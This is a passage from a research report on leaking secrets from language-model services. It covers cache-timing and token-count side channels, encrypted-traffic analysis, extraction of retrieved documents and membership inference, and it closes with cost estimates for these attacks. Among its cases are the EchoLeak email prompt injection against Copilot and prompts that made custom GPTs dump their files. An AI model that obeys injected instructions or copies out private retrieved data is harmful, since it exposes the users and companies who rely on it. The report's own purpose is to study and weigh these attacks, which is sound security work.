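If the known opening is "Imagine you are", the attacker sends a batch of identical dummy requests that continue it with an implausible token such as "%", then the real guesses, then more dummies. While the first dummies run, the server caches their text, so the waiting dummies match the cache for one token beyond the opening. A correct guess does too, because the victim's prompt is in the cache, but wrong guesses match only the opening. The correct guess therefore comes back between the two groups of dummies, and the wrong ones come back last.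 The attacker needs only the order of the replies, which network delays are much less likely to disturb.

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model running on one A100 chip. They used three sets of prompts and varied what the attacker knew beforehand. The table gives the average number of guesses per token.

| Type of prompt | Attacker knows nothing | Attacker knows the template and wants the user's input | Attacker knows the input and wants the template |
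|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 126 | 68 | 21 |
| Instruction | 172 | 50 | 18 |
| Fill in the blanks | 212 | 132 | 59 |

A few rare words account for most of the guesses. When the attacker knew the template or the input, over 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses. The first part of the word "Frankish", in a question about European history, took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. In the most worrying example, an attacker who knew the template of a fitness planner needed only 60 guesses to obtain a user's sex, age, weight and height.

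These counts leave out the dummy requests. The server handled up to 16 requests at once, and the attack needs more dummies than that on each side of the guesses, so each round includes at least 34 dummies. The experiments behind these counts sent one guess per round, so the 126 guesses for a token of a role-play prompt involve over 4,400 queries, including dummies. An attacker can send fewer dummies per guess by testing dozens of guesses in one round, but some of those guesses may turn out to be unnecessary.

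The reported 95% success rate for an attacker without background knowledge includes partial recoveries. The attack fully recovered 899 of 1,000 instruction prompts, 120 of 153 role-play prompts and 56 of 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts. It worked well with up to about 200 simulated users, who together sent less than one request per second. With more users, the server ran out of memory and discarded the victim's prompt before the attack finished.

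### Guessing a whole field or a whole question

Some servers cache text in blocks, so an attacker can't test single tokens. *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested vLLM, another popular serving program, with blocks of 16 tokens. An attacker has to get all 16 right before the delay changes. The researchers therefore attacked a mock medical consultation service with a form that inserted a patient's age, sex, illnesses and symptoms into a fixed prompt. The attacker filled in the same form, so the fixed text matched automatically, and worked through the fields in order.

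They modelled the prefill time as proportional to (n − k) · n, where n is the number of tokens in the prompt and k is the number already in the cache. In a prompt of 800 tokens, one more matching block shortens the time by 2%. After 600 practice timings, their program identified the exact number of matching blocks about 87% of the time, and correctly detected whether a whole field had matched at least 97% of the time. To guess the fields, the attacker learned from public conversations between patients and doctors which illnesses go with which ages and symptoms. Timing could confirm illnesses and symptoms equally well, but symptoms were harder to guess, so the attack recovered the exact illness in 62% of cases and the exact symptoms in only 13.5%.

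Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *OptiLeak* that earlier studies understate the risk because their attacks needed many queries. Those studies, they say, looked for new ways to attack and made little effort to guess efficiently. *OptiLeak* uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes guesses, focusing particularly on specialist terms.

Semantic caches make guessing easier still. They store complete answers and reuse them when a new question is similar enough in meaning to an earlier one. A match takes milliseconds and a miss takes seconds, so noise hardly obscures the difference. In a laboratory test of GPTCache, a semantic cache, Song and colleagues tried to detect whether someone had asked about a named person with a particular illness. They detected 81% of such questions with one request and 95% with five differently worded requests.

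The reported false-alarm rate for the five requests averaged 5.6%, but this average includes questions on unrelated subjects, which hardly ever caused a false alarm. When the victim had asked about the same person with a different illness, the rate was 15%. Confirming one suspicion could take a single query, but the attacker had to send about 1,000 unrelated requests to clear the cache before each new round.

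### Live services in 2024

The researchers made all these recoveries on servers they controlled. Song and colleagues also built a document summariser on DeepSeek's live service and played both the victim and the attacker. The victim uploaded documents of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens. The attacker then uploaded 200 candidate documents once each and assumed that any reply within two seconds meant the document was already in the cache. This identified the victim's documents with 89% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 5%. One query per document was enough because the cache saved so much time, but the attack could only confirm documents the attacker already had.

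Both users' requests in this test went through the summariser's account, so DeepSeek was serving only one customer. In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues investigated whether 17 providers shared caches between separate customers (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025).

The researchers sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times, then timed the reply to a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending. For comparison, they timed replies to entirely new prompts. After collecting 250 response times of each kind, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. They counted a provider as caching only if a gap at least that large had a probability below 1 in 100 million without caching. They first sent both prompts from a single account, then from the accounts of two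 members of one organisation, and finally from accounts in two separate organisations.

Tests detected caching at eight providers. Seven of them shared a cache between unrelated customers: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared caches were for embedding models, which convert text into numbers for search. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared their caches only within an organisation.

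The researchers also concluded from the timings that OpenAI's embedding model has the same general design as a chat model, a detail OpenAI had not disclosed. Two prompts with different endings could share a cache, which is possible only if the model processes each token without looking ahead.

A provider that passed the test may still have cached prompts. The audit found no caching at DeepSeek, for example, although Song and colleagues had detected it there a few weeks earlier. At most of the shared caches, the average precision in distinguishing cached prompts from new ones was between 0.70 and 0.90, on a scale where random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1. Those figures are for matches of 4,750 tokens, so they show that an attacker could have recognised a long known text, but not that one could have read an unknown prompt token by token.

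Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. By late December, Song and colleagues could no longer find a stable timing difference on GPT-4o mini, even though OpenAI's service still indicated that it was using the cache.

### How gateways undo the isolation

Providers generally separate caches by the account that sends a request, which may not belong to the person who wrote it. Many developers buy access through a gateway such as OpenRouter, which forwards all its customers' requests under its own accounts, so to the provider the requests appear to come from one customer.

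Fahey tested the effect in November and December 2025 with OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. Two accounts that contacted a provider directly could not detect each other's prompts, but when two customers sent the same requests through OpenRouter, one could detect the other's prompts with all three providers. This stopped when each customer gave OpenRouter their own key for the provider.

Most of the evidence came from the services' own reports of how many input tokens came from the cache, which many provide so that customers can check their bills. Groq reported cached tokens for every test request from the second customer, although the timing difference was not significant. In a direct test with a single account, Groq's cached requests had been slower on average than the new ones. OpenAI reported a match for 4.8% of the second customer's requests. Fireworks provided no such reports when reached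 this way, but its cached requests started 42 milliseconds sooner on average, a clear difference over 250 pairs.

The 42 milliseconds came from a match of 3,891 tokens, so each token saved about 0.011 milliseconds. Even if delays varied by only 10 milliseconds, testing one guess at one token would take about 19 million timings, according to the formula for noisy delays. Timing over the internet was therefore good enough to recognise a long known prompt on this service, but impractical for reading an unknown one.

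In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) studied when the difference between cached and uncached response times is large enough to use. They ran models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on vLLM and measured how much the two distributions of response times overlapped. If a response is equally likely to be cached or uncached, the best guess from one timing is wrong with a probability of half the overlap. An overlap of 1 therefore gives an error rate of 50%, which is no better than chance, and an overlap of 0.2 gives an error rate of 10%.

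Response times for cached and uncached requests overlapped less for longer matching text and for larger models, because a match then saved more work. For the smallest model, the saving was negligible. A faster chip, the H100, narrowed the gap between them by processing uncached text more quickly. On a busy server, most of the delay comes from waiting in a queue, so at high request rates, cached and uncached requests were nearly impossible to tell apart for every model.

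Timing attacks therefore work best with a long match, a large model, an older chip and a quiet server. Heavy server load offers much less protection against attacks that use the order of replies or the count of cached tokens. PromptPeek deliberately fills the queue, because the order of replies reveals information only when requests have to wait. The count of cached tokens doesn't depend on how long the reply takes.

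### Reading a prompt from token counts

In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) first used such counts to check how common shared caches were on OpenRouter, testing 28 models from its rankings for the week of 26 July to 1 August 2026. Each test consisted of four requests. One account sent a long random prompt, a second account sent the same prompt, the first repeated it, and the second sent an unrelated one. If the cache was shared, the reported numbers of cached tokens followed the pattern 0, h, h, 0, where h is the length of the match. The third request checked that the provider was caching at all, and the fourth checked that it didn't report matches for every prompt.

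The second account read the first account's cache on 12 of the 28 models, and those 12 carried about a third of the 28 models' traffic. One model showed no sharing on the tested path, 11 gave inconclusive results, and four were not tested. The result is evidence that sharing was common, but it does not estimate how many requests were exposed.

Sun and colleagues also examined five open-source gateways that companies can run themselves. None gave each customer a separate account with the provider by default, and when two customers shared an account, all five leaked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Operators can't easily fix this. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and an operator can't simply buy more organisations. Anthropic separates them by workspace but allows only 100 workspaces per organisation, so a gateway with more customers than that has to put some in the same workspace unless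 it opens more accounts or customers bring their own. Using a provider directly may not always prevent leaks either. At one of three providers that Sun and colleagues accessed without a gateway, two teams appeared to share cached text, though the experiment didn't establish why.

A cache match shows that some customer recently sent the same text, but not which one. This is enough to confirm that a leaked system prompt is genuine and still in use, possibly with a single query. Most caches require a minimum match, often 1,024 tokens. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor begin every request with thousands of tokens of publicly available instructions, so an attacker can copy these to meet the minimum and then start guessing what comes next.

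Sun and colleagues did this on one live service, with a Grok model that reported the exact number of cached tokens. The target was a sequence of eight words, each drawn from four candidates the attacker knew. A higher count was not enough to confirm a guess, because the attacker's own guesses also entered the cache. For every guess, they therefore sent a second version of the prompt with a beginning the victim had never used. Any match in that version had to come from the attacker, so subtracting its count from the first gave the victim's contribution.

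The attack found all eight words in 128 queries. There are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences, so it recovered 16 bits, an average of an eighth of a bit per query. Setting up the victim and repeating everything without it took another 130 queries, and the difference disappeared when the victim was absent.

This was a favourable case. With a list of 2,048 words instead of four, the same procedure would take 98,370 queries for eight words, or about 49,000 without the control run, which is about 560 queries for each of the target's 88 bits. An attacker who tried likely words first could need fewer. Two other Grok models on the same service gave less precise counts, rounded to blocks of 128 tokens, so most single-token matches would not show. In two live attempts with eight candidates per word, the correct word stood out at every position the researchers evaluated, but each time one wrong candidate's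 request failed to find the cache at all. The procedure then stopped because it could no longer compare the candidates fairly.

On all of these services, an attacker can use the cache only to confirm a guess, so the correct guess must already be on the attacker's list. Pennas and colleagues estimated how often it would be. They searched four collections of prompts and found personal information in 19% to 76% of the prompts, depending on the collection. When they hid this information and asked a small language model to fill it in, the model succeeded for 23% to 53% of the prompts that contained any.

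### What encrypted traffic reveals

An observer of encrypted traffic can see the size of each packet in a reply, and encryption adds a predictable amount to the size of the packet's contents. If each packet contains one token, the observer can work out how many characters each token has.

In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to translate a sequence of these lengths into a likely sentence, using each recovered sentence as context for the next. An enormous number of sentences can fit the same lengths, but chatbots write in a recognisable style and often open with stock phrases, which narrows the options. The researchers accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's replies and correctly inferred the subject of 55%. They demonstrated the attack on ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. It depends on seeing individual token lengths, so providers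 can block this version by padding packets or sending several tokens together.

Grouping tokens still leaves a pattern of sizes and delays. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft (2025) tested whether that pattern reveals the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and used 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora as ordinary traffic. They sent both sets to 28 models, recorded the encrypted replies, and trained classifiers to recognise the topic from packet sizes and timing. They kept 20 of the 100 versions out of the training data to check that the classifiers could recognise the topic in new wordings.

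For many of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations they found with the share of their alarms that were right. McDonald and Bar Or also estimated that, for many models, an observer could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic.

This last result is less certain than it sounds, because a classifier that made no mistakes on all 11,716 unrelated questions could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 1 in 3,900. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce two or three false alarms, while the classifier would have at most a one-in-five chance of finding the one real target, so most alarms would be wrong. The experiment also covered only one topic, and real conversations may be longer and more varied than Quora questions.

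The attacker sends all the training queries from their own account and can then classify each of the victim's conversations without sending any more. Each classification reveals at most 1 bit, and the attacker can't ask a follow-up question or make the victim repeat the conversation.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding, another way to speed up a model, produces a more informative pattern. A fast helper drafts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all at once, keeping the draft up to the first token that it would not have written itself. Several tokens arrive together when the draft is good and only one when it is bad, so the size of each burst depends on the text.

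In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) used the bursts to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. When the models' replies varied little, accuracy ranged from about 78% to 100% across four versions of the technique, compared with 2% for guessing. With more random replies, it fell to 24% for one version but stayed above 99% for another. Correctly identifying one of 50 prompts gives 5.6 bits from a single reply, many times more than a typical refusal gives.

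The paper also reports reading text from a private data store at more than 25 tokens per second. The store holds documents from which the helper in one version of speculative decoding copies passages as drafts. When the model accepts a long draft, the attacker can infer that the store contains the words the model has just written. The model writes many words per second and each burst of output tests several of them, so the attacker learns far more than one yes/no answer per query.

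At 25 tokens per second, a side channel is faster than many direct dumps, so side channels aren't always slow. But that rate counts tokens that the main model would have written anyway. Speculative decoding speeds up the model's output without changing it, so the model rejects a draft containing a random password unless it would have produced that password itself. The attack is therefore fast at confirming predictable text, such as standard code or well-known passages. The rate can't be converted into bits per second without knowing how predictable the tokens were, and it doesn't show how long it would take to extract a secret that the model can't guess.

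## Retrieved documents: copying passages and testing for their presence

The model's input includes the whole system prompt but only a small part of the document store. The application adds only the passages that best match the user's message, typically two to twenty, so copying the store takes many queries even if every reply reproduces everything the model received.

*External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) splits the attacker's task into getting the search to fetch documents the attacker doesn't yet have and getting the model to reproduce them. Most attacks attempt both in one message, which contains text to steer the search and a request to copy out the results.

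### How many queries it takes to cover a store

The search usually uses an embedding model to convert the passages and the user's message into lists of numbers, then fetches the k passages whose lists are closest to the message's.

Suppose a store has N = 10,000 passages and each query fetches k = 5. If no passage ever came up twice, 2,000 queries would cover the store. But the attacker can't see which passages remain, so later fetches increasingly overlap with earlier ones. If each query fetched five passages at random, it would miss any given passage with probability 1 − k/N, or 99.95%. After n queries, the attacker would on average have copied this share of the store:

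1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

After 2,000 queries, the attacker has an average of 63% of the store. The first query returns five new passages. Once the attacker has half the store, a query returns 2.5 new passages on average, and once they have 99%, it takes about 20 queries to find another new one. The last passage takes another 2,000 queries on average, and the entire store takes about 19,600.

Real searches also return some passages more often than others. A general introduction may match hundreds of questions, while a note about an obscure exception matches hardly any. The last column of the table assumes that half the passages account for 90% of the fetches.

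| Share of the store copied | Queries if fetches never overlap | Queries if fetches are random | Queries if half the passages get 90% of fetches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,390 | 1,930 |
| 90% | 1,800 | 4,600 | 16,100 |
| 99% | 1,980 | 9,200 | 39,100 |

These numbers grow in proportion to the size of the store and assume perfect copying. If the model reproduced a random half of the passages it received, the attacker would need about twice as many queries in the last two columns. An attacker who wants only the passages on one subject can use fewer queries by steering the search towards it.

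### Two experiments from 2024

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, attacked two stores they had built, one with 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients and one with 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron. They sent each store 250 messages combining random web text with a request to repeat the context. Each message fetched two passages, for a total of 500 fetches per store.

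Those 500 fetches produced 452 different emails but only 331 different medical conversations. If the fetches had picked at random from the 200,000 medical conversations, we would expect less than one repeat, but there were 169. Random web text evidently kept leading the search to the same conversations. GPT-3.5 then closely reproduced 112 passages from the medical store (about 0.06% of it) and 208 from the email store (about 0.04%).

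The small percentages don't rule out significant harm. When Zeng and colleagues named particular diseases instead of using random text, 250 messages to GPT-3.5 yielded 148 conversations about those diseases. Phrases that typically come before a phone number or email address yielded 205 pieces of personal information from the Enron store.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, attacked a real product, OpenAI's custom GPTs. A plain request to copy the retrieved text failed, so they asked the GPTs to run their own file-search tool and display its raw output. All 25 GPTs they tried, from fields such as law, finance and medicine, leaked text from their files, 17 after one query and the other eight after two. The average query yielded about 750 words.

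Getting some text is much easier than getting all of it. The researchers sent 100 queries each to two more GPTs, using questions the GPTs had written about their own files. They recovered 41.7% of a 77,000-word Harry Potter novel, but only 3.2% of a collection of Wikipedia articles with 1.57 million words. The second attack recovered more text, about 50,000 words compared with 32,000, but from a collection 20 times larger. At that rate, copying the whole collection would have taken about 3,100 queries, even if later responses had not overlapped more with earlier ones. The result for the novel may be too high, because the model could have reproduced parts of it from its training data.

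The GPTs in this experiment ran on OpenAI's models of March 2024, which the company has since replaced several times. Telling a model in its system prompt not to repeat the retrieved text helped little at the time. In a separate test on the open model Llama 3, this instruction reduced the researchers' measure of reconstructed text from 88.9% to 87.6%.

### Copying most of a small store

Later attacks waste fewer queries on passages they have already copied. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses each copied passage to look for others. A program on the attacker's machine replaces tokens in the passage until an embedding model places the altered text far from the original. It makes six versions of each passage, also far from one another, and sends the most distant first. The altered text doesn't have to make sense, because its only purpose is to steer the search.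 Each query ends with an instruction for the model to copy out whatever the search has fetched.

The researchers tested the attack on five stores of 1,000 documents each. They repeated the tests with Llama Guard, a safety filter that checks both the input and the reply, and counted blocked queries towards the attacker's total.

| Store | Model | Queries to copy half | Share copied by the end | Share copied with the filter | Queries the filter blocked |
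|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-BioASQ | Llama 3.2 (3B) | 997 | 69.7% | 58.0% | 16.7% |
| Mini-Wikipedia | Phi-3.5-mini | 942 | 68.5% | 50.7% | 40.8% |
| Neural Bridge | Llama 3.2 (3B) | 453 | 79.3% | 75.3% | 10.8% |
| TREC-COVID | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 219 | 92.1% | 91.8% | 6.7% |
| SciDocs | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 208 | 96.9% | 96.3% | 1.2% |

The attack sent 2,000 queries to each of the first three stores and 1,000 to each of the others. A document counted as copied if the extracted version scored above 0.5 on ROUGE-L, so the percentages include imperfect copies.

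If queries fetched documents at random and the first 208 copied half of a store, the next 208 would copy half of what remained, and so on. This predicts that 1,000 queries would copy 96% of SciDocs, almost exactly the measured share. For Neural Bridge, it predicts 95% after 2,000 queries, but the attack copied only 79%. Some documents in that store were apparently much harder to reach than others. If a store of 10,000 documents behaved like these five, copying half of it would take between about 2,100 and 10,000 queries. The study didn't test stores of that size, and its target models are small.

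*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes more capable models among its targets. The researchers gave each of six attacks 200 queries and measured how many different passages it copied as a share of the maximum possible, which is 200 times k, the number of passages retrieved per query. Against GPT-5.1 with a store of Enron emails, the best attack scored 83%. If each query retrieved five passages, that would be about 830 passages, or 8% of a store of 10,000.

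The same attack scored 88% against Gemini 3 Flash but 7% against DeepSeek-V3, where a different attack scored 64%. The attacks reached similar numbers of passages with each model, so most of the variation came from whether the model copied them when asked. Models that were better at following instructions tended to leak more.

Zhang and colleagues found that an attack's overall success is roughly its success at reaching passages multiplied by its success at getting the model to copy them. For example, one attack on GPT-5.1 reached 58.9% of the passages it could have reached, and 27.0% of its queries led the model to copy something. The product is 15.9%, close to the attack's measured score of 15.4%. An attacker who has solved one of these problems can therefore improve the result only by working on the other. Coşğun and colleagues had already largely solved copying for the Neural Bridge store.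 When they replaced the model's replies with perfect copies of the fetched passages, the attack still needed 412 queries to get half the store, compared with 453 before.

The evidence is mixed on whether fetching more passages per query speeds up copying as expected. Zeng and colleagues increased the number of passages fetched (k) from one to four and found little extra leakage, probably because Llama 2 tended to copy only part of one passage. *ALDEN* (2026) reports that its attack extracted more from the same model when k was higher. Huang and colleagues also found that copying from document stores was often incomplete, whereas attacks on assistants' stored memories recovered nearly everything.

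### Questions that look ordinary

A message that asks the model to copy out its context is easy to recognise. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, tested six attacks against four defences. One defence used a language model to block messages that seemed intended to extract documents. It blocked most queries from five of the attacks. This was far more than Llama Guard blocked in the SNAPRAG tests, presumably because the language model was checking specifically for extraction.

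The exception was IKEA, an attack that asks natural questions about the store's subject and never requests a copy, so the filter receives what look like a curious customer's questions. The attack starts with a list of topics. If a question about one topic gets a useful answer, it tries neighbouring topics. Otherwise, it makes that topic less likely to come up again.

Another defence, a similarity threshold, removes fetched passages that are only loosely related to the message. It cut the share of new passages among those fetched by an attack called DGEA from 61% to 24%, because its messages are unnatural text that is often far from every passage in the store. For IKEA, the share rose from 25% to 31%, but this doesn't mean that IKEA found more new passages, because the threshold also reduced the total number fetched. Still, the threshold didn't stop IKEA as it did DGEA, since IKEA's questions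 are about the store's subject. A stricter threshold stopped nearly every attack but also hid useful passages from honest users.

Answers to ordinary questions paraphrase the retrieved passages and leave much of them out. On a Vietnamese medical store, the overlap in wording between the replies and the retrieved passages was 2% for IKEA, which asks such questions, and about 99% for DGEA. Coşğun and colleagues found a similar difference with RAGCrawler, which also asks natural questions and chooses each one using a map of the information it has already gathered. With 1,000 queries, it got useful answers that drew on 38% to 84% of the documents in their five stores, but it closely reproduced at most 1% of the documents.

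Neither of these figures shows how much the attacker learned. A passage counts as reached even if the answer used only one sentence of it, and a faithful paraphrase of the whole passage may not count as a copy. If the store contains a novel, its wording is what matters, and these attacks recover little of it. If it contains a price list or a set of repair instructions, a competitor may need only the facts.

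### EchoLeak: one email and no queries

An attacker who can't use an application may still be able to place text where the application will find it. EchoLeak, a vulnerability that security researchers disclosed in 2025, allowed this kind of attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and their company's files.

As Balashov and colleagues describe it, the attacker sent an employee a harmless-looking email with hidden instructions. When Copilot later read the email while answering a question, the instructions made it take sensitive data from the employee's files and send it to a server outside the company, without the employee clicking on anything. Balashov and colleagues reproduced the idea in a simulation, where the assistant wrote the secret into a web address. When software loads such an address, for example to display a picture, it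 sends the secret to the server's owner.

The disclosure showed that the attack could get past the defences of a widely used product, including a classifier Microsoft had built to detect hidden instructions. The attack was a demonstration, and Microsoft said no customers were affected. The company fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything.

The fix closed one route, but a model that reads a stranger's email alongside a company's files may still follow instructions in the email. In their simulation, Balashov and colleagues found that small variations, such as different kinds of image links, got past simple filters. They blocked the attack by preventing the assistant from using an outside email and internal files in the same query. This also prevents the assistant from looking up the company's delivery dates to answer a customer's email.

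EchoLeak was a direct dump, but the attacker sent no queries. The employee's own question set it off, so limiting the number of queries per user would not have helped. Copilot fetches only what its user may read, but that didn't help either, because the user was the victim. The attacker could get only material that Copilot could read while answering, which is far less than a company's entire archive but can be enough for someone who wants a specific document, such as an unannounced merger plan.

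### Testing whether a document is in the store

Membership inference also works on document stores, provided the attacker already has the document or knows much of what it says. Song and colleagues used timing to recognise documents in a cache, but with a store, the answers can reveal whether a document is there. The same test has legitimate uses, such as checking whether a company has put a publisher's books into a store without permission.

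*Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) builds each query from two parts. The first is a short, natural description of the document that includes its key terms, so that the search will retrieve the document if it is in the collection. The second is a question that the target model can answer correctly only if it has retrieved the document. For a report on a small clinical trial, the description might mention the drug and the hospital, and the question might be how many patients dropped out. A language model writes the description once, then a series of questions to go with it. None of the queries requests a copy of the document or mentions a secret.

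The number of questions needed depends mainly on how often the model would answer correctly without the document. Suppose the questions have yes/no answers, and the model gets 90% of them right with the document and 50% by guessing. With 25 questions and a pass mark of 19, the attacker would wrongly report an absent document 0.7% of the time and miss a present one 1% of the time. If the questions instead ask for exact details, which the model gets right 80% of the time with the document and 2% without it, five questions with a pass mark of two would give a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 0.7%.

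Those rates are invented, and the calculation treats the answers as independent, which they may not be. If a description fails to retrieve the document, every question that uses that description will fail. The store may also contain another document with the same facts, such as a press release about the same trial, or the model may have learned the facts in training. The attacker can check the last possibility by asking the same model the questions without the store.

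Even a low false-positive rate can be too high when most of the tested documents are absent from the store. Suppose an attacker uses the five-question test on 10,000 documents, of which 100 are in the store. The test finds 99 of those but also wrongly flags about 38 absent documents, so more than a quarter of its positive results are wrong. With a pass mark of three instead of two, it finds 94 and wrongly flags about one.

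For this reason, *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (2026) judges attacks mainly by the share of documents they detect at a low false-positive rate. One attack sends a question with progressively longer openings of the document's text, measures how closely each of the model's predictions matches the true words, and adds up the results with a different weight for each length. Like the trial questions above, this needs only the model's final output and no token probabilities. The paper tests its attacks on equal numbers of present and absent documents, a much easier mixture than an attacker would usually face.

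### When one bit is the whole harm

A membership test provides at most 1 bit, but for some documents, that bit is the secret.

Suppose a clinic treats only drug and alcohol addiction. It keeps its patients' files in a document store that the assistant on its public website also searches by mistake. The clinic has told the assistant never to reveal a patient's name or diagnosis. A man in a custody dispute suspects that his former wife is a patient there. He has never seen her file, but he knows she broke her wrist in a cycling accident, is allergic to penicillin, and had her gall bladder removed at 31.

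He describes a patient with that injury and that allergy, and asks the assistant how old the patient was when she had the gall bladder operation. If the assistant answers 31 and then gets several similar details right, her file is almost certainly in the store. Because the clinic treats only addiction, he now knows why she went there.

*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives a more familiar example of a medical leak, in which someone asks about the side effects of radiation therapy and the answer includes details that identify a patient. A filter for names and diagnoses might catch that reply, but it would not flag the replies to the former husband, which contain only an age and other details he already knew.

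His attack would also count as a failure under the methods researchers use to score extraction attacks, since he copied almost nothing from a store of perhaps thousands of files. Unlike a stolen password, which a company can replace within minutes, his former wife's medical history can't be changed, and she may never find out that he knows about it.

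## What a query budget allows

The man in the custody dispute needed only a handful of questions, while an attacker who reads a password through small changes in an assistant's refusal rate may need over a million. The argument for treating slow extraction as a minor risk is that each bit takes many queries, attackers can't make that many, someone will notice a long attack, and a direct dump is usually easier.

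The claim that each bit takes many queries is true of only some side channels. As calculated earlier, a yes/no fact can take from one query to 13,500 or more, depending on how much it changes the refusal rate. Whether anyone notices depends on monitoring, which is a separate matter from the number of queries needed. The other two claims support the conclusion in different ways. If attackers can't make enough queries, slow extraction fails. If a dump is easier, slow extraction may still work, but it adds little risk because the attacker would get the secret from the dump anyway.

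### The price of a million queries

In December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, a query with 500 input tokens, including the hidden prompt, and 100 output tokens would cost 0.2 cents, so 3,000 queries would cost $6. The same queries would cost 30 cents on Claude Haiku 5.5, the company's cheapest current model.

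The table applies these query counts to secrets of different sizes. The error rate is 1% per bit except in the last row, where it is 1% for the whole code.

| What the attacker wants | Refusal rates | Queries | Cost on Sonnet 5.5 | Cost on Haiku 5.5 | Time at one query a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes/no fact | 50% or 55% | 2,150 | $4.30 | $0.22 | 36 minutes |
| A yes/no fact | 50% or 52% | 13,500 | $27 | $1.35 | 3.8 hours |
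| One of 16 possible refund limits | 50% or 52% | 54,000 | $108 | $5.40 | 15 hours |
| A 95-bit code | 50% or 52% | 1.3 million | $2,600 | $130 | 15 days |
| A 95-bit code, all of it correct | 50% or 52% | 3.3 million | $6,600 | $330 | 38 days |

An attacker who needs the whole code would have to use the number of queries in the last row, because a 1% error rate on each bit would usually leave at least one bit wrong.

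Many applications have system prompts much longer than 500 tokens. A prompt of 5,000 tokens would add one cent to each query on Sonnet 5.5, five times the cost of everything else. But the prompt is the same every time, so the developer can cache it, and Anthropic charges only $0.10 per million tokens for cached input on this model. With caching, the 1.3 million queries would cost about $3,200 instead of about $15,400.

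An attacker who queries the model directly, for example to train a decoder, can halve the price by submitting requests in batches. The answers don't come back immediately, but the delay hardly matters to someone who is asking the same question thousands of times and doesn't need one answer before sending the next query.

These sums would deter someone who is merely curious about a chatbot's instructions, but probably not a thief who expects the code to open a company's customer database. Almost anyone could afford to extract a single yes/no fact.

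### Who pays, and what the limits allow

Often the attacker doesn't pay for queries. A visitor to a shop's website can use its help desk for free, while the shop pays the model's provider for every message. The attacker's own money limits the number of queries only when they have to buy access to the application or the underlying model.

The provider's limits on the developer still apply. Anthropic's *Rate limits* page lists limits of 4,000 to 13,000 requests a minute on Sonnet 5.5 for established customers, depending on their tier. At the lower rate, 1.3 million queries would take less than five and a half hours, so the 15-day figure results from assuming one query a second. New customers may start with lower limits, which rise as they use the service. A separate limit restricts sudden increases in any customer's use.

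Spending caps are much tighter for small customers. Anthropic caps monthly spending at $500 on its Start tier, $1,000 on Build and $200,000 on Scale. At 0.2 cents a query, $500 buys 250,000 queries, which a customer sending 4,000 a minute would use up in about an hour. Service then stops until the first of the next month, unless the customer gets a higher limit.

Suppose an attacker sends one query a second to an application whose developer is on the Start tier. Even if nobody else used the application, the developer's $500 would run out in less than three days, after about 250,000 queries. At 13,500 queries per bit, the attacker would learn about 18 bits of the 95-bit code. The cap would stop the attack, but by taking the application offline for every customer. At refusal rates of 50% and 55%, the same number of queries would yield all 95 bits, with about one of them wrong on average.

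Developers can set a far tighter limit on each user. If an application accepts 100 messages a day per account, an attacker with one account needs 30 days to send 3,000 queries, about four and a half months to send the 13,500 required to extract a yes/no fact, and 35 years to send 1.3 million. Such a limit barely affects honest help desk customers, but it could be too strict for a programming assistant.

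These constraints can be combined into a single estimate of the attacker's query budget N, ignoring detection:

N = min(M / c, a · m · T)

Here M is the money available, c is the attacker's cost per query, a is the number of accounts they can keep open, m is the number of messages each account can send per day, and T is the number of days before the secret changes. If the application is free, c is zero and only the second term matters. An attacker with 1,000 accounts and a limit of 100 messages a day could send 1.3 million queries in 13 days, so a limit per account is effective only to the extent that opening more accounts is difficult.

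### How long the secret lasts

If a secret code changes every night, an attacker who sends one query a second can send 86,400 queries before each change. At 13,500 queries per bit, that reveals 6.4 bits, which are worthless once the code changes. But at 4,000 queries a minute, the attacker could send 5.8 million a day, more than enough to extract the whole code. Changing the code nightly therefore protects it from slow extraction only if the developer also limits the query rate.

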